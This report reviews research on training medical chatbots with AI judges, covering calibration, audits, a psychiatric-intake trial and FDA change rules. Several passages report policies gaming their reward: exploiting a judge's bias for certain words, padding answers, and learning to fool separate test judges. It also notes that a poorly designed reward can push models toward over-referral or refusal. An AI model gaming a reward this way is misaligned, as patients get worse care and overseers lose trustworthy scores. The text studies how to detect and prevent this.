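Shrinking the bonus for certain words delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. On HealthBench, hacking began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 133 with 0.3. Even 0.3 is a large bias, so these runs don't show whether a very small one would be harmless. They do suggest that removing only part of a judge's bias may only delay hacking.

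The calibration of Agnihotri and Kapoor's mathematics judge held up fairly well, but over only 100 steps. Four of the six hacks in CHERRL began later than that, so a longer run might have given a different result.

### An agent that audits the training log

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find out from the training log when hacking began. The agent could read the questions, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late answers, guessed what the shortcut was and then narrowed down when it appeared.

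The better version identified hacking in all six hacked runs. Its dates for the hacking were off by 20 steps on average, but never by more than 6 once the researchers allowed for the uncertainty in their own dates. Each audit cost about 5 cents. Simpler monitors that examined a fixed sample of steps one at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

The agent was better at detecting when hacking began than at identifying the shortcut. For example, it described the friendly closings as "meta-commentary padding", so a person would still have to read the answers before changing the reward. It also worked on complete logs after training. The researchers had two unhacked runs but report no test on them, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown.

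### Fresh ratings and scheduled refitting

The direct remedy for outdated human ratings is to collect new ones on the policy's current answers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model and then trained the policy again.

Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Keeping the labels from all the rounds worked much better than the alternatives, so old ratings are worth using alongside new ones. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the safe choice, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

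The models were tiny (the policy had 410 million parameters), and a larger reward model supplied the preferences. Four rounds of 1,000 clinical comparisons would cost about $37,000 at the Rwanda study's price, if a comparison costs the same as a rating. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that fresh labels can also reinforce a fault that tends to accompany good answers, because a preference label doesn't record why the rater chose that answer.

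No study has established how often a clinical team should refit its judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with planted errors in which using a fully reliable checker at every tenth step made a permanent plateau temporary. Preventing collapse required a reliable check at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. Clinicians cannot work at that rate, and rating just one group of eight answers at every second step of a 450-step run would cost about $16,500. A real training step uses many groups, so the full cost would be higher.

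A fixed schedule is also hard to choose when hacking can start at step 68 or step 478. It would be cheaper to check for hacking with a few ratings and refit only when it appears. Suppose clinicians check 50 newly credited criteria early in training and another 50 later. If the share of wrong credits has risen from 39% to 65%, as it did under the weak judge, they would probably detect the increase, because the margin of error on the 26-point difference is about 19 points. They could not reliably detect a 10-point rise with samples this small.

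### Stronger judges, early stopping and new criteria

The best direct evidence in health is for using a stronger judge. In the medical runs, it kept the exploitation rate down and more than halved the decline in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 as rated by GPT-5.4. It also helped more than early stopping would have. Stopping the weak-judge run at its peak would have avoided a loss of 1.5 HealthBench points, while the strong judge's best score was 2.7 points above that peak.

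Strengthening a judge against known tricks is less dependable. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge retrained on strings of text that had fooled it. The retraining prevented all eight collapses seen before, but a new search found strings that still made the judge pass wrong answers 9–31% of the time. In another study, policies trained with more capable reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the separate judge used to test them.

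Early stopping requires almost no extra resources, but it needs a signal from outside the reward. In every run that Mahmoud and colleagues report, the training judge's scores were at or near their highest at the end, so they gave no reason to stop. The outside signal could come from the self-internalization gap, a separate panel or a small sample of clinicians' ratings. Stopping early limits the damage but does not fix the reward, so a second run with the same judge can go wrong in the same way.

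Criteria can also change during training. Rezaei and colleagues, whose work Mahmoud and colleagues cite, derive new criteria by comparing pairs of answers as training proceeds. In the fever example, clinicians might notice at step 200 that answers now open with three paragraphs on thermometers. They could then add a criterion against delaying the advice on urgent care, which would apply to every later answer. Adding criteria addresses the inclusion problem better than using a stronger judge, because new criteria can penalise faults that nobody foresaw. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing this approach but did not test it themselves, and no published trial has had clinicians revise the criteria while a health model was being trained.

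### A drifting score and a wrong objective

Refitting the judge helps when its scores no longer match those clinicians would give under the same criteria, but not when the criteria themselves reward the wrong thing. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. A long answer meets nine and a short one meets seven, and clinicians agree with the judge's verdict on each criterion. They still prefer the short answer because the long one hides the urgent advice. Refitting the judge to the clinicians' verdicts would leave the scores at 0.9 and 0.7, so training would continue to favour the long answer.

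A team can tell these faults apart by asking clinicians for two kinds of judgement on the policy's current answers:

| What clinicians do | Warning sign | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the judge's criteria | They reject more of its verdicts than before | The score has drifted | Refit or replace the judge |
| Compare current answers with older ones, without the rubric | They prefer the older answers although the verdicts are right | The objective is wrong | Change the criteria or their weights |

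Clinicians should make the comparison before they see the rubric, since reading it could draw their attention to the items it lists. If both warning signs appear, it makes sense to repair the criteria before recalibrating the judge, because changing them afterwards would make the new calibration out of date.

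## Testing the trained model with clinicians

Checking whether a rising reward reflects better answers requires clinicians to compare the trained model with the original without knowing which is which. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) did this at Google with a model that conducts a psychiatrist's first interview with a patient. Psychiatrists agreed with the AI judge that training had improved the model, but they often disagreed with it about which cases the model handled better.

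### Training on simulated patients

The policy, a small model called Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, interviewed a patient in writing, then submitted a ranked list of diagnoses and a management plan. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the patient from a written profile. The patient volunteered some facts, gave others only in answer to a specific question, and shared others only once the interviewer had earned their trust. Before each reply, the simulator updated the patient's mood and honesty based on how the interviewer had behaved.

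In one test scenario, a software developer's employer has demanded psychiatric clearance. He is manic because he started high-dose steroids for asthma two weeks earlier. He mentions the steroids only if the interviewer acknowledges his frustration and explains the medical reason for asking. He also takes blood pressure drugs that make it risky to use lithium, a common treatment for mania.

A language model wrote the 48,243 psychiatric training scenarios, including the correct diagnoses and treatments. Clinicians did not review the scenarios individually. About half of the training conversations used these scenarios, and the rest covered general medicine, history-taking and, in 2% of cases, patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour.

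The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each finished interview on a clinical rubric. The standard version has 28 items:

| Category | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Management, including urgency and safety planning | 7 | 3 |
| Diagnosis | 2 | 3 |
| Rapport and communication | 5 | 2 |
| Psychiatric history and assessment | 5 | 2 |
| Documentation | 9 | 1 |

Training used a more detailed version of the same rubric and subtracted penalties for dangerous mistakes:

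$$R = 3C - P_{\text{critical}} - P_{\text{adversarial}} - E$$

Here $C$ is the clinical score from 0 to 1, and $E$ covers technical errors and interviews of 30 turns or more. $P_{\text{critical}}$ is 3 for a contraindicated treatment and 2 for an invented fact, a premature diagnosis or revealing the management plan too early. $P_{\text{adversarial}}$ is 2 for a missed warning sign or a breached boundary, and 1.5 for a missed critical question or under-triage (sending a patient to less urgent care than they need). Only the largest penalty in each group counts.

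Suppose one interview with the developer has a clinical score of 0.8 but ends with a recommendation for lithium, which the judge flags as contraindicated. Its reward is 2.4 − 3, or −0.6. A clumsier interview that scores 0.5 without a flag gets a reward of 1.5. For each scenario, the policy held several conversations with the patient, and GRPO reinforced those with rewards above the group's average.

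### Where psychiatrists' judgement came in

Clinicians designed the framework for generating scenarios, and 54 psychiatrists reviewed the 128 candidate test scenarios, approving 127. Psychiatrists also rated the finished model. But Schmidgall and colleagues describe no step that fitted the judge to psychiatrists' scores. The "calibration protocol" in their appendix is for the human raters, who scored five practice transcripts and then spent 90 minutes on a video call agreeing how to use the scales. The trial therefore tested an AI reward that had not been corrected using human scores.

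### The blinded trial

Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients in 60 of the approved scenarios. In each scenario, the same psychiatrist talked to both the trained and the original model, in random order and at least 48 hours apart. Both models had the same instructions and tools. Fifteen other psychiatrists then rated the 120 transcripts without knowing which model had conducted the interview.

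The trained model received the higher total score in 46 of the 60 pairs, or 76.7% (95% confidence interval 64–87%). A different psychiatrist scored each interview in a pair, so this is not quite a preference, and some of the 14 losses may reflect differences in how strictly the raters scored.

| Measure | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills, from 1 to 5 | 2.32 | 3.04 |
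| Good communication practices followed | 65.2% | 82.0% |
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Inappropriate treatment recommended | 20.0% | 11.7% |

The psychiatrists who played the patients provided the communication figures, and the raters provided the rest. The last difference could be due to chance, as could the trained model's small lead on a questionnaire about satisfaction with the doctor (3.01 against 2.79 out of 5). A scale measuring the bond between patient and therapist showed no difference, but most of its questions did not suit a single interview and only 21 pairs had usable answers.

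The trained model's interviews were also far longer, with a median of 60 turns compared with 8 for the original, and a quarter ran past 100. The psychiatrists playing patients might have guessed from the length which model they were talking to, and a real patient might give up before the end. Training had penalised long interviews, but with simulated patients the trained model's median was only 16 turns, so the penalty rarely applied. A team that tested only with the simulator would have missed this problem.

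### The failures that remained

For the safety test, two expert panels agreed on what a chatbot has to cope with. Clinicians from several specialties settled on 21 risks, such as a patient who conceals suicidal thoughts or fabricates symptoms to obtain drugs. Mental health experts settled on 18 relational skills, such as recognising that a user has become dependent on the chatbot. The team used both lists to build 256 adversarial cases. An AI judge counted the failures:

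| Failure | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Contraindicated treatment | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Missed warning sign | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Under-triage | 30.5% | 12.9% |

The model still under-triaged 33 of the 256 cases, meaning that it did not send a patient in a life-threatening crisis to urgent or emergency care. This happened most notably when the patient hid the crisis behind ordinary physical complaints. In the 127 less adversarial test scenarios, the trained model left out at least one critical question 60.6% of the time, down from 96.9%.

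A filter on the model's output can block a dangerous prescription but cannot detect when the model has failed to ask a necessary question. Schmidgall and colleagues therefore recommend live monitoring and review by a clinician, as well as checklists that prevent an interview from ending too early.

The reward may have contributed to the remaining under-triage. Sending a patient home lowered the clinical score for urgency, but only the largest penalty in a group counted, so a policy that had already missed a warning sign received no extra penalty for sending the patient home. The team did not test a version that added the penalties together. Having psychiatrists check a sample of these cases would also help, since the 12.9% figure depends on the AI judge's ability to recognise under-triage.

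### Right about the model but not about the cases

The AI judge also scored the 120 transcripts from the trial. It gave the trained model the higher score in 55 pairs, compared with the psychiatrists' 46:

| | Psychiatrists favoured trained | Psychiatrists favoured original |
|---|---|---|
| Judge favoured trained | 41 | 14 |
| Judge favoured original | 5 | 0 |

The judge and the psychiatrists agreed on 41 of 60 pairs, or 68.3%. Two raters who favoured the trained model as often as they did, but chose the pairs at random, would be expected to agree on 72.2%. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.683 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722), or −0.14. The judge missed all 14 pairs in which the psychiatrists thought the original model had done better.

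Kappa understates the judge's agreement with the psychiatrists because it ignores the size of each difference. The judge's five votes for the original model were all near-ties. Rank correlations use more of the information in the scores. The judge's scores correlated with the psychiatrists' at 0.58 across the trained model's interviews and 0.57 across the original's. For the gain in each scenario (the trained model's score minus the original's), the correlation was only 0.40.

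Some scenarios are easier than others, which probably helped the judge reach 0.58. Subtracting one score from the other removes those differences in difficulty, but it also combines the errors of two ratings. If the gains are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.40 means the judge and the psychiatrists would agree about 64% of the time on which of two scenarios had improved more.

A judge can be right about the average and still be poor at this. In the invented example below, both sets of scores show the same average improvement:

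| Scenario | Gain according to psychiatrists | Gain according to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| 2 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| 3 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| 4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| 5 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Average | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Average divided by standard deviation | 0.9 | 4.4 |

The judge's scores correctly show that the model improved overall, but their rank correlation with the psychiatrists' ratings is only 0.1, and they show a clear gain in the one scenario where the model got worse. When training improves most cases, a judge that detects any part of the improvement will rate the trained model higher nearly every time.

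Each transcript had one human rater, so the trial cannot show how well two psychiatrists would have agreed on the gains or how much better than 0.40 a judge could do. If two psychiatrists' ratings also correlated at about 0.40, the judge would be as good as a second psychiatrist.

GRPO relies on ranking several interviews by the same policy with the same patient, and the figure doesn't directly measure that either. Such interviews are probably harder to rank than interviews by two very different models.

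### Separating the judge from the simulated patient

The last row of the invented example is an effect size, the average gain divided by how much the gains vary. In the trial it was 0.71 for the psychiatrists' scores and 1.48 for the judge's scores on the same transcripts. Different psychiatrists rated the two interviews in each pair, which adds variation and lowers the effect size, while a single judge scored them all. The judge's higher effect size therefore doesn't mean that the average gain in its scores was twice as large.

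The average gains are closer than the effect sizes. The average gain in the judge's scores was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 0.84 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The gain in the psychiatrists' ratings of clinical skills was 0.73 points. The comparison is rough because the judge and the psychiatrists used different items, but it suggests that noisier human ratings account for much of the difference in effect size.

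The simulated patients inflated the results. When the simulator replaced the psychiatrists who had played patients, the average gain under the same judge increased from 0.21 to 0.34. The original model's score rose by 0.10 and the trained model's by 0.23. The trained model may have learned what works on this simulator, though the two settings also used different chat interfaces.

The effect sizes for each category suggest that the judge and the simulator distort different things:

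| Category | Psychiatrists rating, psychiatrists as patients | Judge rating, psychiatrists as patients | Judge rating, simulated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and assessment | 0.88 | 1.29 | 2.15 |
| Rapport and communication | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.83 |
| Diagnosis | 0.55 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
| Management | 0.31 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Overall | 0.71 | 1.48 | 2.11 |

The effect on rapport was twice as large with simulated patients as with psychiatrists playing the patients, but the effect on management was the same. This makes sense because the simulator determines how a patient responds to kindness but has less influence on which drug the model then recommends. The trained model's rapport scores with the two kinds of patient were almost uncorrelated (0.09).

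The judge and the psychiatrists differed most on management. Some of this difference is noise, because the psychiatrists' figure comes from a single question. But management has one of the largest weights in the rubric, so a team with few clinical ratings could sensibly start with it.

The judge may also have given too much credit for length. The gains in its scores correlated at 0.41 with the number of turns the trained model had added, compared with 0.18 for the gains in the psychiatrists' scores. The difference was barely statistically significant. A length adjustment fitted to the psychiatrists' ratings might remove this bias, but rating more interviews with simulated patients would not fix the simulator.

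The measured gain also depended on the judge. Across all 127 test scenarios with simulated patients, training raised the overall reward (rescaled to 0–1) by 0.270 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and by 0.165 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The gain was about 40% smaller with Luna, a judge from another company, either because Luna is stricter or because the policy had learned to write in a way that Gemini scores highly.

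When the team automated both the rater and the patient, the correlation between the gains in the judge's scores and those in the psychiatrists' scores fell to 0.09. Fully automated testing therefore showed that the model had improved, but gave almost no information about where it had improved.

### How two other projects checked their rewards

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for general medicine, training Gemini 3.5 Flash with GRPO on about 57,000 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the interviews in eight separate calls, each covering one part of the rubric. On new adversarial cases scored by the same system, missed warning signs fell from 45.5% to 31.5%, while under-triage stayed at about 4%.

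Physicians then compared the trained and original models on 97 other cases. Unlike the psychiatrists, they saw both interviews side by side, which removes the problem of some raters being stricter than others. They preferred the trained model in 87.6% of cases overall and in 90.7% for gathering information. For the safety of the management plan, they preferred it in 42.3% of cases and saw no difference in 54.6%.

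The physicians also noticed differences that an AI judge missed. They preferred the trained model's diagnostic assessment in 66.0% of the cases they compared, which came from a set of 299. Across the full set, automated scores for diagnosis rose only from 4.98 to 5.00 out of 5.

The patients in both interviews were simulated, so the comparison tests the judge but not the simulator. The physicians found 99 of 100 encounters realistic, which is reassuring, but the psychiatric study is a reason for caution. A transcript can seem realistic even if a real person would have reacted differently to the same questions. On two external tests of diagnosis, the trained model scored 4.2 and 6.5 percentage points higher than the original, but either gain could be due to chance.

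In *DOCTOR-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward after every turn. An AI evaluator scores each reply on eight qualities, but a serious failure overrides the total. A reply that fails on safety gets −1, and one that fails on reasoning or accuracy gets −0.75. The model gets a further reward if its final diagnosis is right. Its HealthBench score rose from 25.1 to 36.3, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

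Five people without medical training compared the trained model's conversations with those of four other models and ranked it first for coherence, staying in role, clarity and empathy. Two physicians rated its clinical competence as comparable to GPT-5's, although GPT-5 had scored 46.4 on HealthBench. Ratings from only two physicians are weak evidence that HealthBench exaggerates the gap. The comparison with GPT-5 also cannot isolate the effect of the reward, because the underlying models differ.

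Lai and colleagues did use physicians to check the reward more directly. They measured how well the physicians' scores agreed with the evaluator's. The physicians also reviewed past exchanges that the system had retrieved to guide the policy and had selected partly for their high rewards. Of the exchanges they reviewed, the physicians judged 84% clinically helpful and none harmful.

### A trial that would isolate calibration

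Comparing a trained policy with its original model measures the combined effect of everything in training. To find out what human calibration adds, a team has to train two versions of the policy, one with the corrected reward and one with the uncorrected reward. Both versions need the same starting model, scenarios, number of training steps and KL penalty.

The team could train a third version to check whether any benefit comes from the clinicians' judgement. They would shuffle the clinicians' ratings among the interviews, fit the same kind of correction to the shuffled ratings and train on the corrected rewards. If this version did as well as the one trained with the real ratings, the benefit would have come from a side effect, such as a change in the spread of the rewards. Each version needs several training runs, because results vary from run to run.

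The ratings used for the correction should come from interviews with simulated patients, because the judge scores such interviews during training. Before training starts, clinicians should also rank several interviews that the same policy held with the same patient. If the corrected judge picks the clinicians' favourite no more often than the uncorrected judge does, the team has little reason to expect a better policy and can stop before paying for the rest of the trial.

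The final test should use people to play the patients, and its scenarios and raters should not have been used in the correction. Each rater should compare the two interviews in a pair, and at least two raters should rate every pair so that the team can measure how well clinicians agree. The team should also report the length of the interviews.

Sixty pairs would probably be too few. The psychiatric trial compared a trained model with an untrained one, and the difference between two trained models is likely to be smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the trial would need:

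| True share of pairs won by the corrected version | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 68% | About 60 |
| 60% | About 195 |
| 55% | About 780 |

These figures assume no ties and treat each pair as independent. They also don't allow for differences between training runs.

The trial should use a separate sample of cases to measure safety. If the policy trained on the uncorrected reward under-triaged 12.9% of adversarial cases, detecting a fall to half that rate would take about 325 cases for each policy. Clinicians should decide whether each patient needed urgent care, because using the AI judge would bring back the errors the trial is meant to measure. The team should also set a limit on under-triage in advance, so that better communication cannot make up for sending home more patients in danger.

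## What health and other high-stakes uses require

A limit on under-triage in the final trial can keep a dangerous model away from patients, but it comes too late to affect what the model learns. Most rubric rewards add up points, so a policy can recover the points it loses for missing an emergency by giving enough other good advice. Several other ordinary choices become unsafe when errors can cause serious harm, including testing only a random sample, fitting one correction for all patients, and using the same cases to adjust the reward and to show that the model is safe.

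### Alternatives to adding up points

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has 50 points, 10 of them for advising emergency care. Answer A omits that advice but meets every other criterion, so it scores 40 / 50, or 0.8. Answer B gives the advice and earns half of the other points, so it scores 30 / 50, or 0.6. Answer C says only "Go to the emergency department now" and scores 0.2. The table shows how four rules would score them:

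| Rule | A: everything except the emergency advice | B: the advice and half the rest | C: the advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of points | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Veto | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Constraint, at a price of 0.3 per omission | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A veto gives zero to any answer that omits the advice. A constraint limits how often the policy may omit it:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[\text{score}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{advice omitted} \mid \text{emergency}) \le 1\%$$

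The algorithm subtracts a penalty for each omission, raising the penalty while omissions exceed the limit and lowering it once they don't. Any penalty above 0.2 puts B ahead of A. The worst-case rule scores the emergency advice and the rest of the answer separately, then uses the lower score.

A larger weight would also work for this pair. The advice would have to be worth more than 20 points for B to beat A, and more than 40 to ensure that other advice could never make up for leaving it out.

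Each rule has drawbacks in training. If all eight answers in a GRPO group omit the advice, a veto gives them all zero and the policy learns nothing from them. The constraint's penalty is the same for all eight, so it cancels out and training goes back to rewarding the other 40 points. Under the worst-case rule, A and C tie, although C is far better for someone having a heart attack. A veto also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge overlooks the advice in answer B, the reward falls from 0.6 to 0.4 under the sum, but to zero under the veto.

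The larger danger is over-referral. If no criterion penalizes needless hospital referrals, the safest way for a model to earn reward is to send everyone to hospital, or to refuse to answer and tell everyone to see a doctor. Suppose 10,000 people each ask a question, 200 of them have emergencies, and a stricter reward cuts missed emergencies from 10% to 1%, which catches 18 more. If it also raises needless referrals among the other 9,800 people from 5% to 15%, it adds 980 needless hospital referrals, or about 54 for each extra emergency caught.

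Clinicians and patients have to decide how many needless visits are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency, and the reward has to reflect their decision. If they consider a missed emergency 99 times as bad as a needless visit, the policy should refer anyone whose chance of an emergency is above 1%. A veto on missed emergencies with no penalty for needless referrals in effect makes that ratio infinite.

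### What happened when researchers changed only the sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the source of the fever example, tested different ways of combining the same medical criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and measured two things. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, and appropriateness is the score on physicians' consensus criteria that played no part in training. An AI judge scored both, and the figures for the trained models are averages of three training runs:

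| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One group for everything | 33.5 | 36.9 |

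With the ordinary sum, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. Changing the weights or shortening the answers barely helped. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss.

In an all-or-nothing group, an answer earns the group's points only if it meets every criterion. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria. Improving on one raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance of meeting the other two. If the policy meets each of those two 10% of the time, the improvement adds 3% of what it would add if the criteria were scored separately and summed. If it meets each 90% of the time, the improvement adds 2.4 times what it would add under separate scoring. The policy therefore gains much more from completing a group than from meeting a few easy criteria.

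A failure clause cancels a group's points if the answer does something specific, such as delaying urgent care. Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to see how the rewards would change. Adding a needless high-risk test raised the summed reward by 0.3 points but lowered the reward with failure clauses by 5.8. Deleting the most important recommendation, the worst mistake, lowered the summed reward by only 0.9 points and the reward with failure clauses by 2.2, which is still a small penalty.

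Asking the judge for one overall score worked about as well as using strict groups, so these results don't show that a strict veto is best. The benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. Putting all the criteria in one strict group weakened learning, because all the responses in about two-thirds of the GRPO groups then got the same reward. Every version in the table scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. Training a model to imitate existing good answers, without any reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3, but that model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam.

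Appropriateness is also a single score, so it does not show whether a policy missed fewer emergencies or sent more people to hospital needlessly. A team should measure missed emergencies and needless referrals separately. The most practical design is probably a veto or large penalty for a few clearly dangerous failures, a penalty for needless referrals, and ordinary points for the rest. This design does not guarantee safety, since the psychiatric-intake reward had large penalties for dangerous mistakes and its policy still under-triaged some patients.

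### How many cases it takes to rule out a rare harm

Suppose clinicians rate 300 of a model's answers and find none that is dangerous. If the true share of dangerous answers is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ answers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 clean answers, the limit is about 1%, so a service that answers a million questions a month could be giving 10,000 dangerous answers a month. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean answers, which would cost about $27,500 at the Rwanda study's price for a clinician's rating. One dangerous answer among the 3,000 would raise the limit to 0.16%. If clinicians notice only 80% of dangerous answers, the team needs 3,750 clean answers to reach 0.1%.

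An AI judge can screen many more answers than clinicians can, but human ratings are still needed. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians review a random sample of the answers the judge has passed, because the judge cannot flag a failure it does not recognise. If the judge passes 100,000 answers and clinicians find nothing wrong in a random sample of 300, up to about 1,000 of the 100,000 could still be dangerous.

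Sampling by severity helps here too, as it did with the judge's bias on emergencies. If emergencies are again 2% of questions, a random sample of 300 would include about six. Even if the model answered all six well, the upper limit on the share of emergencies it mishandles would be 39%. If the team instead collects 300 emergencies and finds no failures, the limit is 1% of emergencies, or 0.02% of all questions. A random sample would need about 15,000 answers to establish the same limit.

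This works only if the 2% figure is right and the collected emergencies resemble real ones. The team still needs some random cases to catch dangers nobody expected.

### When a good average hides a bad correction

The same problem affects patient groups. Suppose 90% of questions are in English and 10% are in Kinyarwanda. The AI judge picks the more reassuring of two answers less often than clinicians do in English, by 2 percentage points, and more often in Kinyarwanda, by 18 points. Its average error across all questions is zero, so a single correction would change nothing, and the policy would learn to give Kinyarwanda speakers false reassurance.

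A random sample of 300 pairs would include only about 30 in Kinyarwanda. If the judge and the clinicians disagree on 30% of Kinyarwanda pairs, rating 150 pairs in each language instead cuts the margin of error for that rate from about 19 percentage points to about 8.

Collecting equal numbers of ratings for every group soon becomes impractical, though. Two languages, three age groups and two types of question (emergency and routine) make 12 groups, with 25 ratings each. A common remedy is partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group has few ratings. If groups' biases typically differ from the average by 10 points, an estimate of 18 points from 30 ratings would shrink to about 9.5.

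Partial pooling reduces the average error across groups, but if the bias really is 18 points, it leaves almost half of that bias in place for the people who most need the correction. Partial pooling is reasonable for groups that face similar risks, but where a wrong answer could kill someone, the team should collect more ratings from the group. Neither correction can help where the judge gives every answer the same score, as with demographic bias in Rwanda.

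### Why the judge cannot also supply the proof

Even a large set of ratings is insufficient if the same cases have already shaped the model. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that once a team uses an AI judge's scores to train or choose a model, the judge becomes part of the treatment. The judge's agreement with clinicians shows only that it matches their verdicts on answers like those tested. Training on its scores favours errors it fails to detect, so the new answers no longer resemble the tested ones. A better score from that judge is therefore no evidence that patients will get better care, and someone independent of the judge has to check.

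They also apply this to informal choices. A team that keeps the higher-scoring of two prompts is using the judge to select, even if it never trains anything. A hospital that uses the scores to decide which notes a clinician will read is doing the same.

Suppose a team tries 20 prompts that all produce acceptable answers 90% of the time, and tests each on a separate set of 300 cases. By chance alone, the top-scoring prompt will appear to produce acceptable answers about 93% of the time. Retesting it on fresh cases would bring its score back to about 90%, but retesting it on the same 300 cases would not.

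Real examples also support the argument. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one AI judge but by 13.1 points according to a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. These results are not evidence of harm to patients, and the training studies they cite did not measure such harm either. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe their specific requirements as proposals that need testing, and 19 of their 66 references are preprints.

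They propose testing the new system against the one it would replace, on sealed cases. The assessors should have had no part in building the judge and should not know which system wrote an answer or how the judge scored it, because seeing the scores could sway them. In a mammography study they cite, wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. The team should also decide in advance what result would be acceptable and when to withdraw the system. Small, reversible changes need less evidence than large ones.

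Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for sealed cases. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warn in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (2025) that models may have seen the test questions in training. They cite a study in which small changes to a coding benchmark lowered the scores of 51 models by an average of 39%. HealthBench's questions and criteria are also public, and several of the policies in earlier sections were trained on some of them.

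A team with only 300 ratings can use all of them to adjust the reward. Those ratings cover answers from before training, so the team will need new ratings of the new answers anyway. For these, it has to set aside unused questions and, ideally, clinicians who did not help to write the rubric, since those who did may overlook in the answers what they left out of the rubric.

They also propose showing that AI labels can replace clinicians' labels by training a second model on the same number of clinicians' labels. This is harder to carry out because 10,000 labels would cost about $92,000 at the Rwanda price. A company could do this once to validate a method, but could hardly repeat it before every update.

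After release, the team has to tell a change in the judge from a change in the model. Rescoring a fixed set of clinician-rated answers shows whether the judge has changed, while fresh audits show whether clinicians still accept its verdicts for current patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest tracking the audits with CUSUM charts, which add up small departures from normal. If clinicians usually reject 10% of the judge's verdicts, the chart could add 0.85 for each rejection and subtract 0.15 for each acceptance, never going below zero. If the rejection rate then rises to 25%, the total grows by an average of 0.1 per case and reaches an alarm level of 5 after about 50 cases.

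### What regulators require when a model changes

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease can count as a medical device. FDA's current guidance on planned changes to AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a manufacturer submit a plan describing the changes, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. The guidance is not binding, but the manufacturer has to follow the plan once FDA has authorised it.

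The December 2024 version of the guidance describes what a retraining plan should cover. The manufacturer should list which parts of the model may change, including the loss function, and what will trigger retraining. It should keep test data away from the developers, generally take them from different sites than the training data, and check results for high-risk patient groups. If clinicians' judgements serve as the reference, it should report how many clinicians took part, their qualifications and how they settled disagreements. If the updated model fails its tests because of the planned change, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm's summary of the current version, also lists monitoring in real use, with rollback plans and checks for worse performance in particular groups.

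Under such a plan, a company could retrain a triage chatbot on new ratings from the same kinds of patients. Extending the chatbot from adults to children would probably require a new submission, because FDA generally expects planned changes to keep a device within its existing use. A significant change that departs from the plan would probably require one too.

The guidance covers retraining the judge in less detail. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that it sets no validation thresholds for AI judges. A judge that blocks unsafe answers in the live product is arguably part of the device. Retraining a judge used only in development doesn't affect patients until the company trains the policy on its scores, and the new policy then has to pass the plan's tests. If the plan named the old judge, switching judges could itself depart from the plan. Abou Mrad and colleagues want manufacturers to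 document an independent clinical evaluation of each update that a judge has selected.

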